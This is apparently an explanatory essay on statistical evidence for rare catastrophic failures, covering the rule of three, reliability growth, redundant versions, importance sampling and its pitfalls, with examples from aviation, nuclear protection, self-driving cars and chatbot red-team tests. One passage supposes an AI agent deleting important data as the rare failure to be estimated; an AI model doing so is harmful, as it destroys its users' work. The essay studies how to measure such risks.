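# Can surrogate and simulated evidence support claims that a system rarely fails catastrophically?

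## The claim that a system rarely fails, and what it takes to test it directly

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and other hazardous equipment, and AI researchers have begun to work out what one would look like for a large language model. Most safety cases depend on the claim that the system will fail catastrophically so rarely that society can accept the risk.

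The target failure rates are very low. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) cites as an example of tying reliability to consequences. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024), a paper on image classifiers, lists other targets. Industrial parts in continuous use at the strictest safety level, SIL 4, may fail at most 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and road vehicles at most 10⁻⁸ times per driving hour. In Britain, the probability of a reactor failure that could kill more than a hundred people should be below 10⁻⁷ per year.

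All of these are failure rates, meaning the probability of a specified failure per unit of exposure. The unit depends on the system. A reactor's shutdown computer acts only when something goes wrong in the plant, so engineers count its failures per demand, while flight controls work continuously, so engineers count their failures per hour. The unit may be a mile for a car and a conversation for a chatbot. Field exposure means operation of the actual system in its actual conditions of use, measured in whichever unit applies.

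A failure rate also belongs to a particular use of the system, because a fault does harm only when a situation comes along that triggers it. The distribution of situations that the system meets in real use is its operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the relation for a program that always responds to the same situation in the same way:

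failure probability = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency of situation x in the operational profile, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails in that situation and 0 otherwise. Two customers with identical software and different profiles therefore have different failure rates. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another, so its estimated reliability changed substantially with the assumed mix of the two. Using the formula also requires a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether the program failed, and graders make mistakes.

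When a system has too little field exposure to show that it rarely fails, developers argue from stand-in evidence. Simulation runs the system, or a model of it, in an artificial world. Importance sampling draws samples in which failures are common, then reweights them to recover the original probability. A scenario library is a catalogue of situations, often with parameter ranges and frequencies, that developers test the system against. Near misses are events that came close to the failure. Developers can also use data from an earlier version or a similar system that has already run for a long time. Whether they need stand-in evidence depends on how much direct testing can show, which is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

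### A clean record, a bound and a level of confidence

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 520 harmful requests and gets no harmful answer. That is a fact about the test. "Fewer than one request in a thousand gets a harmful answer" is a claim about the chatbot's failure rate, and it is true or false regardless of what anyone has tested. "We are 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand" is a claim about the strength of the evidence. People easily infer a low failure rate from a test with no failures, even though the test may fall far short of supporting it.

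*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the length of tests that try to provoke harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without giving one. If the true rate is one in 10,000, that chance rises to 95%, and it is still about 80% for a test of 2,100 prompts. At 95% confidence, 520 prompts without a harmful answer support an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174, on the rate of harmful answers, so a developer who wants to claim a rate of one in a thousand needs evidence beyond that test.

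*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of "confidence". In classical statistics, 95% confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires Bayesian statistics, which use the test results to update a prior (a distribution of belief before the test). When the test produces few or no failures, the answer can depend heavily on the prior.

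### The rule of three

The classical bound takes a few lines to derive. Let each trial fail with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves standing at 95% confidence is the one for which that record would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

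p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The approximation is good even for short tests. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts for bounds of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001 as 29, 299 and 2,995 trials without failure. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one failure occurs, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, so reaching the same bound takes over 50% more trials.

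Read the other way round, the rule gives the failure-free exposure that a claim needs.

| Claim | Failure rate | Failure-free exposure at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure of a critical aircraft system | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion hours |
| Industrial part in continuous use, SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |
| Road deaths, at the rate of US drivers in 2013 | 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile | 275 million miles |
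| Chatbot that fails once in 10 million conversations | 10⁻⁷ per conversation | 30 million conversations |
| Reactor protection software, at a modest level | 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why the requirement behind that figure is not absurd. They trace it to an advisory circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration and note that, at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of suffering one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft contains many critical systems, so nobody would want that chance to be much higher. A 10% chance at that rate corresponds to roughly 100 million flight hours, so about thirty such fleets would have to fly their entire working lives without the failure to accumulate three billion hours.

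In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a still larger figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated the average time to the first failure for a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter per hour. Testing one machine would take 10¹⁰ hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they remark that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten.

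The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It starts from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At 50% confidence, a level that car makers sometimes accept for components, the same formula gives about 64 million miles.

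The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a real 20% improvement on human drivers, the cars need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the equivalent injury-free test takes only 3.9 million miles, or two months. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Robotaxis have since driven far more, but only after entering service.

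For the chatbot in the table, even a failure rate of one in 10 million matters, because a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. A popular service could log 30 million conversations quickly, but before release the developer has to generate them, and somebody has to grade them. A person who spent one minute on each would need half a million hours, or about 250 working years. If the developer uses an automatic grader that misses half of the failures, a clean record bounds only the rate of failures that the grader catches, so the bound on the true rate doubles.

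Test prompts are also often not independent. Many are written from the same template or paraphrased from one another, and a model that handles one prompt in such a family well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur applies the usual correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30 million conversations provide about as much information as 9 million independent ones. Kaur treats this as a first-order approximation, but counting correlated prompts as independent certainly overstates the evidence.

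The most serious gap is between the test and the operational profile. A test without failures bounds the failure rate only on the distribution from which the tester drew the trials. If real users bring situations that the test almost never contained, the system could fail in all of them and the test record would look the same. Kaur concludes that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a clean test places no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment, and more trials would not change this. The problem affects chatbots more than reactor protection systems, whose demands engineers can describe fairly well from the physics of the plant.

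### Extrapolating from the debugging record

As developers spend months finding and repairing a program's faults, the intervals between failures usually grow longer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to those intervals and extends it, so its estimate of reliability draws on the whole debugging history, not just the final test.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated the effect of repairs on failure probability for six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the points lay fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A control program that processes ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission needs a failure probability per input of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The fitted line reaches that level after 23 repairs. But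 testing has to reveal a fault before anyone can repair it, and the expected wait for the 23rd fault alone is 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the line holds some eleven orders of magnitude below the last data point.

Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that take inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli found that testing a program that takes one input a minute would still take 19 to 66 years on a test bench running a thousand times faster than real time. Tests of flight control software are harder to speed up because it takes ten or more inputs a second, and checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

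Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down in this way because faults differ enormously in how often they cause a failure, and the frequent ones show up first. Each later repair therefore takes longer to reach and lowers the failure rate by less. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the mean time to failure at that point, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Adams studied large IBM systems and found that about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 per year, compared with 0.2 for removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

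### Redundant versions

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary parts by using several of them. If three components fail independently and the system works as long as two of them do, the probability that any given pair fails together is the product of their individual failure probabilities. The same idea can be applied to software by having separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and taking the majority answer.

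Butler and Finelli give an example in which each of three versions has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per execution. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per execution. At one execution a second, the system then fails with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Testers can measure 10⁻⁶ per execution, so independence would let them replace one infeasible test with three feasible ones. Without independence, the same measurements are compatible with any system failure probability from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

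The claim therefore depends on how often the versions fail together, which is itself rare. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, they would fail together about 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, the team could test for a hundred years and would most likely see no joint failure. It would then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

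When researchers could observe joint failures, they found more than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but failures coincided so often that the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One reason is that programmers make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicated. Redundant versions did improve reliability in the experiments, but nobody can say by how much for a particular system without going back to the long test.

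### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian form, and their result is easier to remember than any table of hours. Let a program run for t₀ hours without failure, and let failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ. Give every value of λ equal weight beforehand, as a rough picture of an observer with no opinion. After the clean run, the observer's belief about λ has the density t₀ · exp(−λt₀). The chance that the program survives another t hours is exp(−λt) averaged over that belief, which works out as

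P(survives a further t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has even odds of running for another year without failure. It must run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds of surviving a billion more. For a 95% chance of surviving t more hours, it must already have run for 19t hours without failure. This is consistent with the rule of three, because under the same belief there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀.

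An obvious objection is that nobody is so ignorant about a program written by competent engineers. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and calculate how much prior belief an observer would need. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million (10⁶) hours, and the system is tested for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer who then gives it a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure must have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the test added four percentage points. They write that to believe in such a system after such a test, "we must initially believe it was a 10⁶ system".

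Support for that belief could come from the record of a development method. But if a method has succeeded on all n of its past projects, an observer without other knowledge should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure. Support could also come from mathematical proof, but a proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Some later work tries to rely on less prior belief, notably conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favourable prior compatible with the few beliefs an assessor can defend.

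Extremely reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, distinguishes the reliability that engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before a system enters service. The safety records of recent airliners had borne out their makers' claims, but the makers' confidence beforehand had come largely from expert judgement. Littlewood cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket as a case where equally competent engineers judged wrongly.

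### Modest claims

Less extreme claims take a manageable number of tests. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence that a protection system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands on the software of the primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, after licensing. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts judged that the evidence available at licensing supported only one in 1,000, but a review of the whole plant's safety case found that this was enough.

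*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at Britain's defence research laboratory, argues that engineers should use numerical estimates of software reliability wherever they can get them. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part C fails, or if a piece of software and its mechanical backup B both fail. B fails with probability 10⁻² and C with probability 10⁻⁵. Analysts who have no figure for the software commonly assume an implausibly low failure probability, which makes C look like the weak point and the one to work on. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, the pair fails with probability 10⁻⁴, ten times more often than C, so the money should be spent on the pair. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough for this decision.

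Ashmore also shows that the tests can be quick to run. His team ran 320 test cases per second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in use. At that rate, a 32-core machine would take less than eight minutes to run the 4.61 million tests that support a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ at 99% confidence. He says the result is valid only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, the test hardware behaves like the real hardware, the requirements are correct, and an automatic grader can judge each result. For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of test cases, and he concedes that 4.61 million hours is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

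The disagreement with the 1993 papers is smaller than it looks, since neither denied that testers can measure moderate failure rates. Design can also help a safety case support a somewhat lower failure rate than testing can show directly. Littlewood describes a complex primary system with a backup so simple that engineers might prove it free of faults. Suppose the primary fails on one demand in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect backup fails whenever the primary does. If the primary's failures are independent of whether the backup is perfect, the chance that the whole system fails on a given demand is at most one in a million, and nobody has to test the system to that level to show it. That independence assumption is much easier to defend than the assumption that different versions of the same program fail independently.

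Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid. They had argued that each kind of evidence can support claims only up to a limit that depends on the system and the confidence wanted, but other writers had wrongly credited them with a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They said they would now put more weight on confidence and always discuss a claim together with the confidence the evidence gives it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this only shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test equipment and the grader could be trusted. Requirements had also become stricter: the proposed design for a new British reactor required 10⁻⁹ failures per demand from its protection system, where Sizewell B's had needed 10⁻⁷ (the one in 1,000 above applied to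 the primary software alone).

Littlewood and Strigini also objected to one use of their argument. The main standard for airborne software relied on good development practice and set no numerical limit on software errors, on the ground that no available method could justify one. Some engineers cited the 1993 paper to defend the standard. Littlewood and Strigini replied that good practice does not guarantee reliable software, and that if a probabilistic analysis leaves little confidence in a system before deployment, the public is better off knowing. Regulators could then set a less stringent requirement for the early years of operation and openly defend it as an acceptable risk.

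### When the software changes

All of these calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout the test. Software rarely does, especially after a failure, because developers repair the fault. The repair may introduce another fault, and Littlewood points out that the earlier history doesn't limit how bad the new one could be. The conservative approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free exposure since the last repair. If a protection system fails on demand 45,000 of a 46,000-demand test, the count restarts at zero after the repair.

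The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues note that a company whose car caused a death in testing would have to redesign it, and that the redesign could make the fatality data obsolete. Developers also continually update the driving software to try to improve it. The old miles might still count if a separate, unchanged safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, largely determines the overall failure rate. Zhao and colleagues offer this argument only as a first approximation, because new driving software also changes which emergencies the subsystem has to handle.

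Language model systems have more parts that can change. Zhao counts the model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the text-generation settings, the documents the model can retrieve, the filters and the routing of requests as part of the system under test. Chen and colleagues found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. The evidence can also become outdated even if the software stays the same, because new users bring a new operational profile and a new grader can change the measured failure rate. A developer who edits the system prompt after 29 million conversations without a failure may need only a million more to reach the target, or may have to start again. To count the earlier conversations, the developer needs an argument, separate from the rule of three, that the edit could not have made the failure more likely.

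## Theory: estimating a rare failure by making it more common

The rule of three applies to a test in which nothing fails. In simulation, where many runs are feasible, a developer can instead keep going until some failures appear and estimate the failure rate from them. The simplest method is naive Monte Carlo, which draws n situations from the operational profile, simulates each one, and divides the number of failures by n.

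Let p be the failure probability. The expected number of failures is np, and for small p the count typically varies by about √(np) from one experiment to the next. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about

1/√(np)

Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% requires observing about a hundred failures, however small p is. At p = 10⁻⁵, that means about 10 million runs, or 116 days on one processor at one second per run. At p = 10⁻⁹, it means about 100 billion runs, or more than 3,000 years.

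Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. It draws situations from an altered distribution, called the proposal, and then reweights them. To do the reweighting, the developer has to know how probable each situation is under both the original distribution and the proposal, but doesn't have to understand why the system fails.

### The estimator

Zhao's formula for the failure probability adds up P(x) · F(x), the frequency of each situation times 1 for a failure or 0 for a success. Let Q(x) be the frequency of situation x under the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) changes nothing:

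p = Σ P(x) · F(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · F(x)

The right-hand side is the average, over draws from the proposal, of the ratio P(x)/Q(x) counted only when the system fails. That ratio is the importance weight, w(x). With n draws from the proposal, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ)

Suppose a lead car brakes hard on one trip in 10,000, and the simulated car behind it crashes on 30% of those trips and on no others. If the proposal makes the lead car brake hard on half of all trips, each hard-braking trip gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 1,500 of 10,000 simulated trips then end in a crash, so the estimated crash rate is about 1,500 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the true rate of 0.0001 × 0.3.

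The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals p, whatever the number of draws. This requires only that the proposal can produce every failure possible under the original distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) states a stricter condition, that the proposal can produce everything the original can. Neither condition limits how far a single estimate may be from p.

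An ideal proposal would make every estimate exact. It contains only failures, in the same proportions in which they really occur:

Q*(x) = P(x) · F(x) / p

Every draw from Q* is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw estimates p with zero variance. But the formula for Q* contains p, the unknown quantity, and drawing from Q* would also require knowing in advance which situations fail.

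Real proposals fall short of the ideal in two ways, which Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate in a formula. If a fraction r of the proposal's draws are failures, the squared relative error after n draws is

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

The term (1 − r)/r is large when failures are still rare under the proposal. D, the chi-square divergence, measures how far the mix of failures under the proposal differs from the real mix. A developer can make failures very common and still get a useless estimate if most of them are kinds that make up little of the real mix.

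In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) relate the number of draws needed to another measure of mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. They show that if this logarithm does not vary too much from one failure to another, the number of draws needed is roughly e raised to the divergence between Q* and the proposal. For naive Monte Carlo the divergence is ln(1/p), which gives the usual 1/p draws.

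### Tilting, cross-entropy and splitting

Exponential tilting is the classical way to build a proposal. It multiplies P(x) by e^(sx), where s sets the strength of the tilt, and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Tilting a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 moves its mean to s without changing its shape.

Suppose an aircraft's controller fails when a gust from the left exceeds four standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. After a tilt of s = 4, half of all draws are failures. Each failure has a weight of e^(8 − 4x), which is 0.00034 at the edge of the failure region and smaller beyond it. Reaching an error of 10% takes about 450 draws, compared with 3.2 million for naive Monte Carlo.

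Tilting requires a formula for the original distribution and knowledge of where the failures are. With many variables, the tilt may need to aim at several separate places. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard solution, which uses dominating points. Each is roughly the most likely failure in its part of the failure region. The proposal has to be a mixture with one tilt for each dominating point, because aiming only at the most likely failure can give failures elsewhere enormous weights.

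The cross-entropy method searches for a proposal when nobody can derive one. It needs a family of candidate distributions, such as bell curves with adjustable means and spreads, and a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two cars. The developer draws runs from the original distribution and sets an easy threshold that, say, the closest 10% pass. The developer then fits the family to those closest runs, weighting each by its importance weight. This selects the candidate that minimises the estimated Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal proposal for that threshold and the candidate. The developer draws new runs from the fitted proposal, tightens the threshold and fits again, repeating until the threshold reaches actual failure. The developer then estimates the failure probability from a fresh sample drawn from the final proposal.

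Angell and colleagues apply a version without thresholds to language models. They draw from a random assortment of candidate proposals and choose the candidate that best fits the weighted failures among the draws. The method needs no score, but it works only if the first draws contain failures.

Multilevel splitting leaves the original distribution alone and approaches the failure in stages. It also needs a score, and it writes the failure probability as a product of probabilities that are each easy to measure:

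p = P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level)

If each of five stages has a probability of one in ten, the failure probability p is 10⁻⁵. The developer simulates a batch of situations, discards those that do not pass the first level and copies the rest until the batch is full again. Each copy then takes small random steps, and the algorithm rejects any step that would take it back below the level. These steps spread the copies over the region above the level in the right proportions, and the next stage begins. If the copies at each stage were fully independent, 4,500 simulations per stage would give an error of about 10%. That is 22,500 simulations in total, compared with 10 million for direct simulation.

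However, copies of a few survivors are not independent, and they may never cross from one failure region to another. Arief and colleagues note that splitting gives unbiased estimates, but that the variance depends on how well the random steps mix the copies. An adaptive version of splitting chooses its levels as it runs. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), very few theoretical results about this version existed outside the idealised case of independent copies.

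Many failures have no natural score. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an AI agent either deletes important data or does not. The perfect score would be the probability that a run will end in failure given what has happened so far, but at the start of the run that probability is p, the quantity being estimated. They therefore keep the yes-or-no definition for counting failures and guide the search with a separate signal, such as the likelihood of a delete command. If the signal is also high in harmless runs, the search wastes some draws. If it misses an important kind of failure, the proposal may almost never produce that kind, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Proposals trained by reinforcement learning for simulated traffic carry the same risk.

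### A missed region

Suppose a system fails in two separate regions. Region A has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and region B has a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so p = 10⁻⁵. A search finds A and misses B. The resulting proposal puts half of all draws in A and one in a million in B. If the relative probabilities within each region are unchanged, each failure in A has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶, and each failure in B has a weight of 9 × 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁶ = 9.

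The developer draws 10,000 situations. The result depends almost entirely on whether any of them come from B.

| Draws from B | Chance | Estimate of p | Apparent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| One | 0.99% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| Two or more | 0.005% | 1.8 × 10⁻³ or more | 71% or less |

The average over all three rows is 10⁻⁵, as expected for an unbiased estimator. But 99 developers in a hundred would get an answer ten times too low, with an apparent error of 1%, and the other would get an answer 90 times too high. An unbiased estimator is correct on average over all possible experiments, but a safety case usually contains the result of only one.

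The true relative error at 10,000 draws is 900%. In the formula of Yang and colleagues, the scarcity term is 1, which is excellent, but the mismatch term is about 810,000. Although this proposal makes failures in A half a million times more common, the developer would need 81 million draws from it to get the error down to 10%, eight times as many as with naive Monte Carlo.

Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition that explains this. For the estimate to settle on the true value, the number of draws must be far larger than the importance weight divided by p, for nearly all failures that would really occur. In the example, nine real failures in ten come from B, where this ratio is 900,000. For naive Monte Carlo, the ratio is always 1/p, here 100,000. The condition is hard to check in practice, because a developer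 who could pick failures at random from those that really occur would not need importance sampling.

Arief and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with bell curves. If the aircraft controller also fails in gusts from the right of more than 3.6 standard deviations, the true failure probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. A proposal centred on the gusts from the left produces a failing gust from the right about once in 70 trillion draws, so in practice the estimate settles at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, one-sixth of the true value, with a small apparent error.

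They also tested existing methods on problems with known answers. One problem had two variables and failure probabilities down to around 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found one dominating point, and its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, while its apparent error was often below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but choosing two required knowing something about the shape of the failure region. In a five-variable problem where failures surrounded a ball of safe situations, even mixtures of up to 75 bell curves underestimated the failure probability, again with small apparent errors.

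### Effective sample size

Developers commonly check importance sampling with the effective sample size, which is supposed to be the number of draws from the original distribution that would give the same accuracy. Almost everyone calculates it from the weights alone:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal and falls towards 1 when one weight dominates. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct how the formula is derived from the definition and conclude that the derivation has too many unjustified steps for the formula to be a reasonable approximation.

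In the example with regions A and B, the effective sample size can look adequate even if none of the 10,000 draws comes from B. Suppose the half of the draws that miss A are ordinary safe situations in their usual proportions, each with a weight of about 2. The effective sample size is then about 5,000. A careful developer might calculate it for the failures only, but this doesn't reveal the problem either. All 5,000 failures come from A and have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 5,000, the maximum possible.

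Now suppose one draw comes from B. The estimate of p rises 900-fold. The effective sample size for the failures alone drops from 5,000 to 1, which signals the problem, but only after the developer has found the missing region. The effective sample size for all draws barely changes, from 5,000 to about 4,990, because one weight of 9 has little effect among thousands of weights of 2.

Elvira and colleagues identify the flaws behind both results. The formula depends only on the weights of the draws that occurred, not on the event whose probability the developer wants. Its value can't fall below 1, even when the estimator has infinite variance, or rise above n, even when a good proposal makes each draw worth far more than an ordinary one. With left-hand gusts alone, 450 tilted draws give as precise an estimate as 3.2 million ordinary ones, but the formula would typically give an effective sample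 size of only a few. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to adjust their search as it runs, but warn that it can stay high even when failures that have not yet appeared make the true mismatch arbitrarily large.

Other checks that use the same draws have similar problems. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will very probably fall below it within some number of draws that depends only on the tolerance, however hard the problem is. Their bound on that number is about 10³⁰³ draws for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is only an objection in principle to using the estimated variance as a check. They propose checking the largest weight's average share of the total instead, but also give a counterexample. In it, the proposal chooses evenly among a million points, while the original distribution puts just over half its probability on one of them.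 There is a 99% chance that 10,000 draws will all miss that point, and all the weights are then equal.

### Covering every region

One remedy is to mix the original distribution back into the proposal, as Angell and colleagues do so that it can produce every output the original can. If half of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 2, and the developer never needs more than about twice as many draws as with naive Monte Carlo. This prevents the worst outcome in the example, but 10,000 draws still miss region B 95% of the time, because draws now land there five times in a million. Only the draws from the original distribution provide any assurance about a region that the search has overlooked, and the rule of three still applies to them.

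Several independent searches are more likely to find B than one. If each search finds B with probability 0.3, ten searches all miss it less than 3% of the time. Once B is found, 64 draws, split equally between A and B, are enough for an error of 10%. The searches must differ in more than their random numbers, though. Ten repetitions of the estimate with the original faulty proposal would all agree on 10⁻⁶ about 90% of the time. Ten searches guided by the same score will all miss a region where the score is low until just before the failure. Disagreement between methods can reveal an error. In a driving test, Arief and colleagues inferred that two estimates were too low because richer proposals had given higher ones. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because nobody knows in advance how likely each search is to find B.

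Arief and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, a certificate that the estimate is not too low. It depends on an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity, which says that if a situation causes a failure, any situation at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. A single safe run therefore shows that a whole box of situations is safe, namely those that are no more extreme in any respect. The method takes the union of these boxes and treats everything outside it as a failure. Because the set outside contains every real failure, its probability is an upper bound on p. A region like B is included in that bound until a safe run shows it is safe, even if no search has reached it.

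The edge of the union of boxes has thousands of corners, each of which may be a dominating point. Arief and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to draw a simpler boundary, and shift that boundary until an optimisation program confirms that no point outside the boxes is classified as safe. They use the same kind of program to find the dominating points of the simplified set one at a time until none remain, then compute the estimate by sampling from a mixture with one tilt per point. If the network is poor, the bound becomes looser but stays valid.

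In a test with a ten-step random walk, the bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability. In the driving test, a simulated car followed a human-driven one for 60 seconds while the lead driver changed speed at random every four seconds. Naive Monte Carlo produced no crashes. With the neural network, the number of dominating points fell from 5,644 to 42. Arief and colleagues calculated that their method would need 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸, while naive Monte Carlo would need 3.7 months.

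The guarantee holds only if the monotonicity assumption does. For the driving test, Arief and colleagues supported the assumption with plots of crashes against pairs of inputs, chosen from five of the fifteen, and they describe the problem as close to monotone. Harder braking by the car in front plausibly makes a crash more likely at every level. But a camera that fails in low sun may work well when the sun is high, and a driving program may handle a pedestrian and a cyclist separately but not a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. If a real failure lies inside a box that the method has cleared, the upper bound omits it, and a reader can't tell this from the output. The method also needs a known input distribution without heavy tails, and the earlier version of the work, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), assumed that the randomness followed a bell curve. Arief and colleagues suggest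 transforming other problems into monotone ones, but offer no guarantee for them yet.

### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Much testing aims only to find failures. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for crashes, and red teams search for prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. These searches can use any method that works, without importance weights, and finding even one failure gives engineers something to repair. But as Yang and colleagues point out, finding a prompt that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure occurs.

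The failures that a search finds set a lower limit on the failure rate. If the developer knows the original probability of each situation, that limit is the total probability of the distinct failures found. Finding region A proves that p is at least 10⁻⁶. A safety case needs an upper limit, which must also account for any failures the search missed.

A search that finds no failures gives an upper limit on the failure probability only if the developer knows how likely the search was to find one. For naive Monte Carlo, the rule of three gives that likelihood, and 300,000 draws will find a failure region of probability 10⁻⁵ about 95% of the time. A search that follows a score has no such formula. It may find a region of probability 10⁻⁹ within minutes and never find another of probability 10⁻⁵. A developer who runs such a search for a month without finding a failure can reasonably be more confident,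 but still needs ordinary draws or a coverage certificate to put an upper limit in the safety case.

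## Theory: how errors in the simulation limit what it can prove

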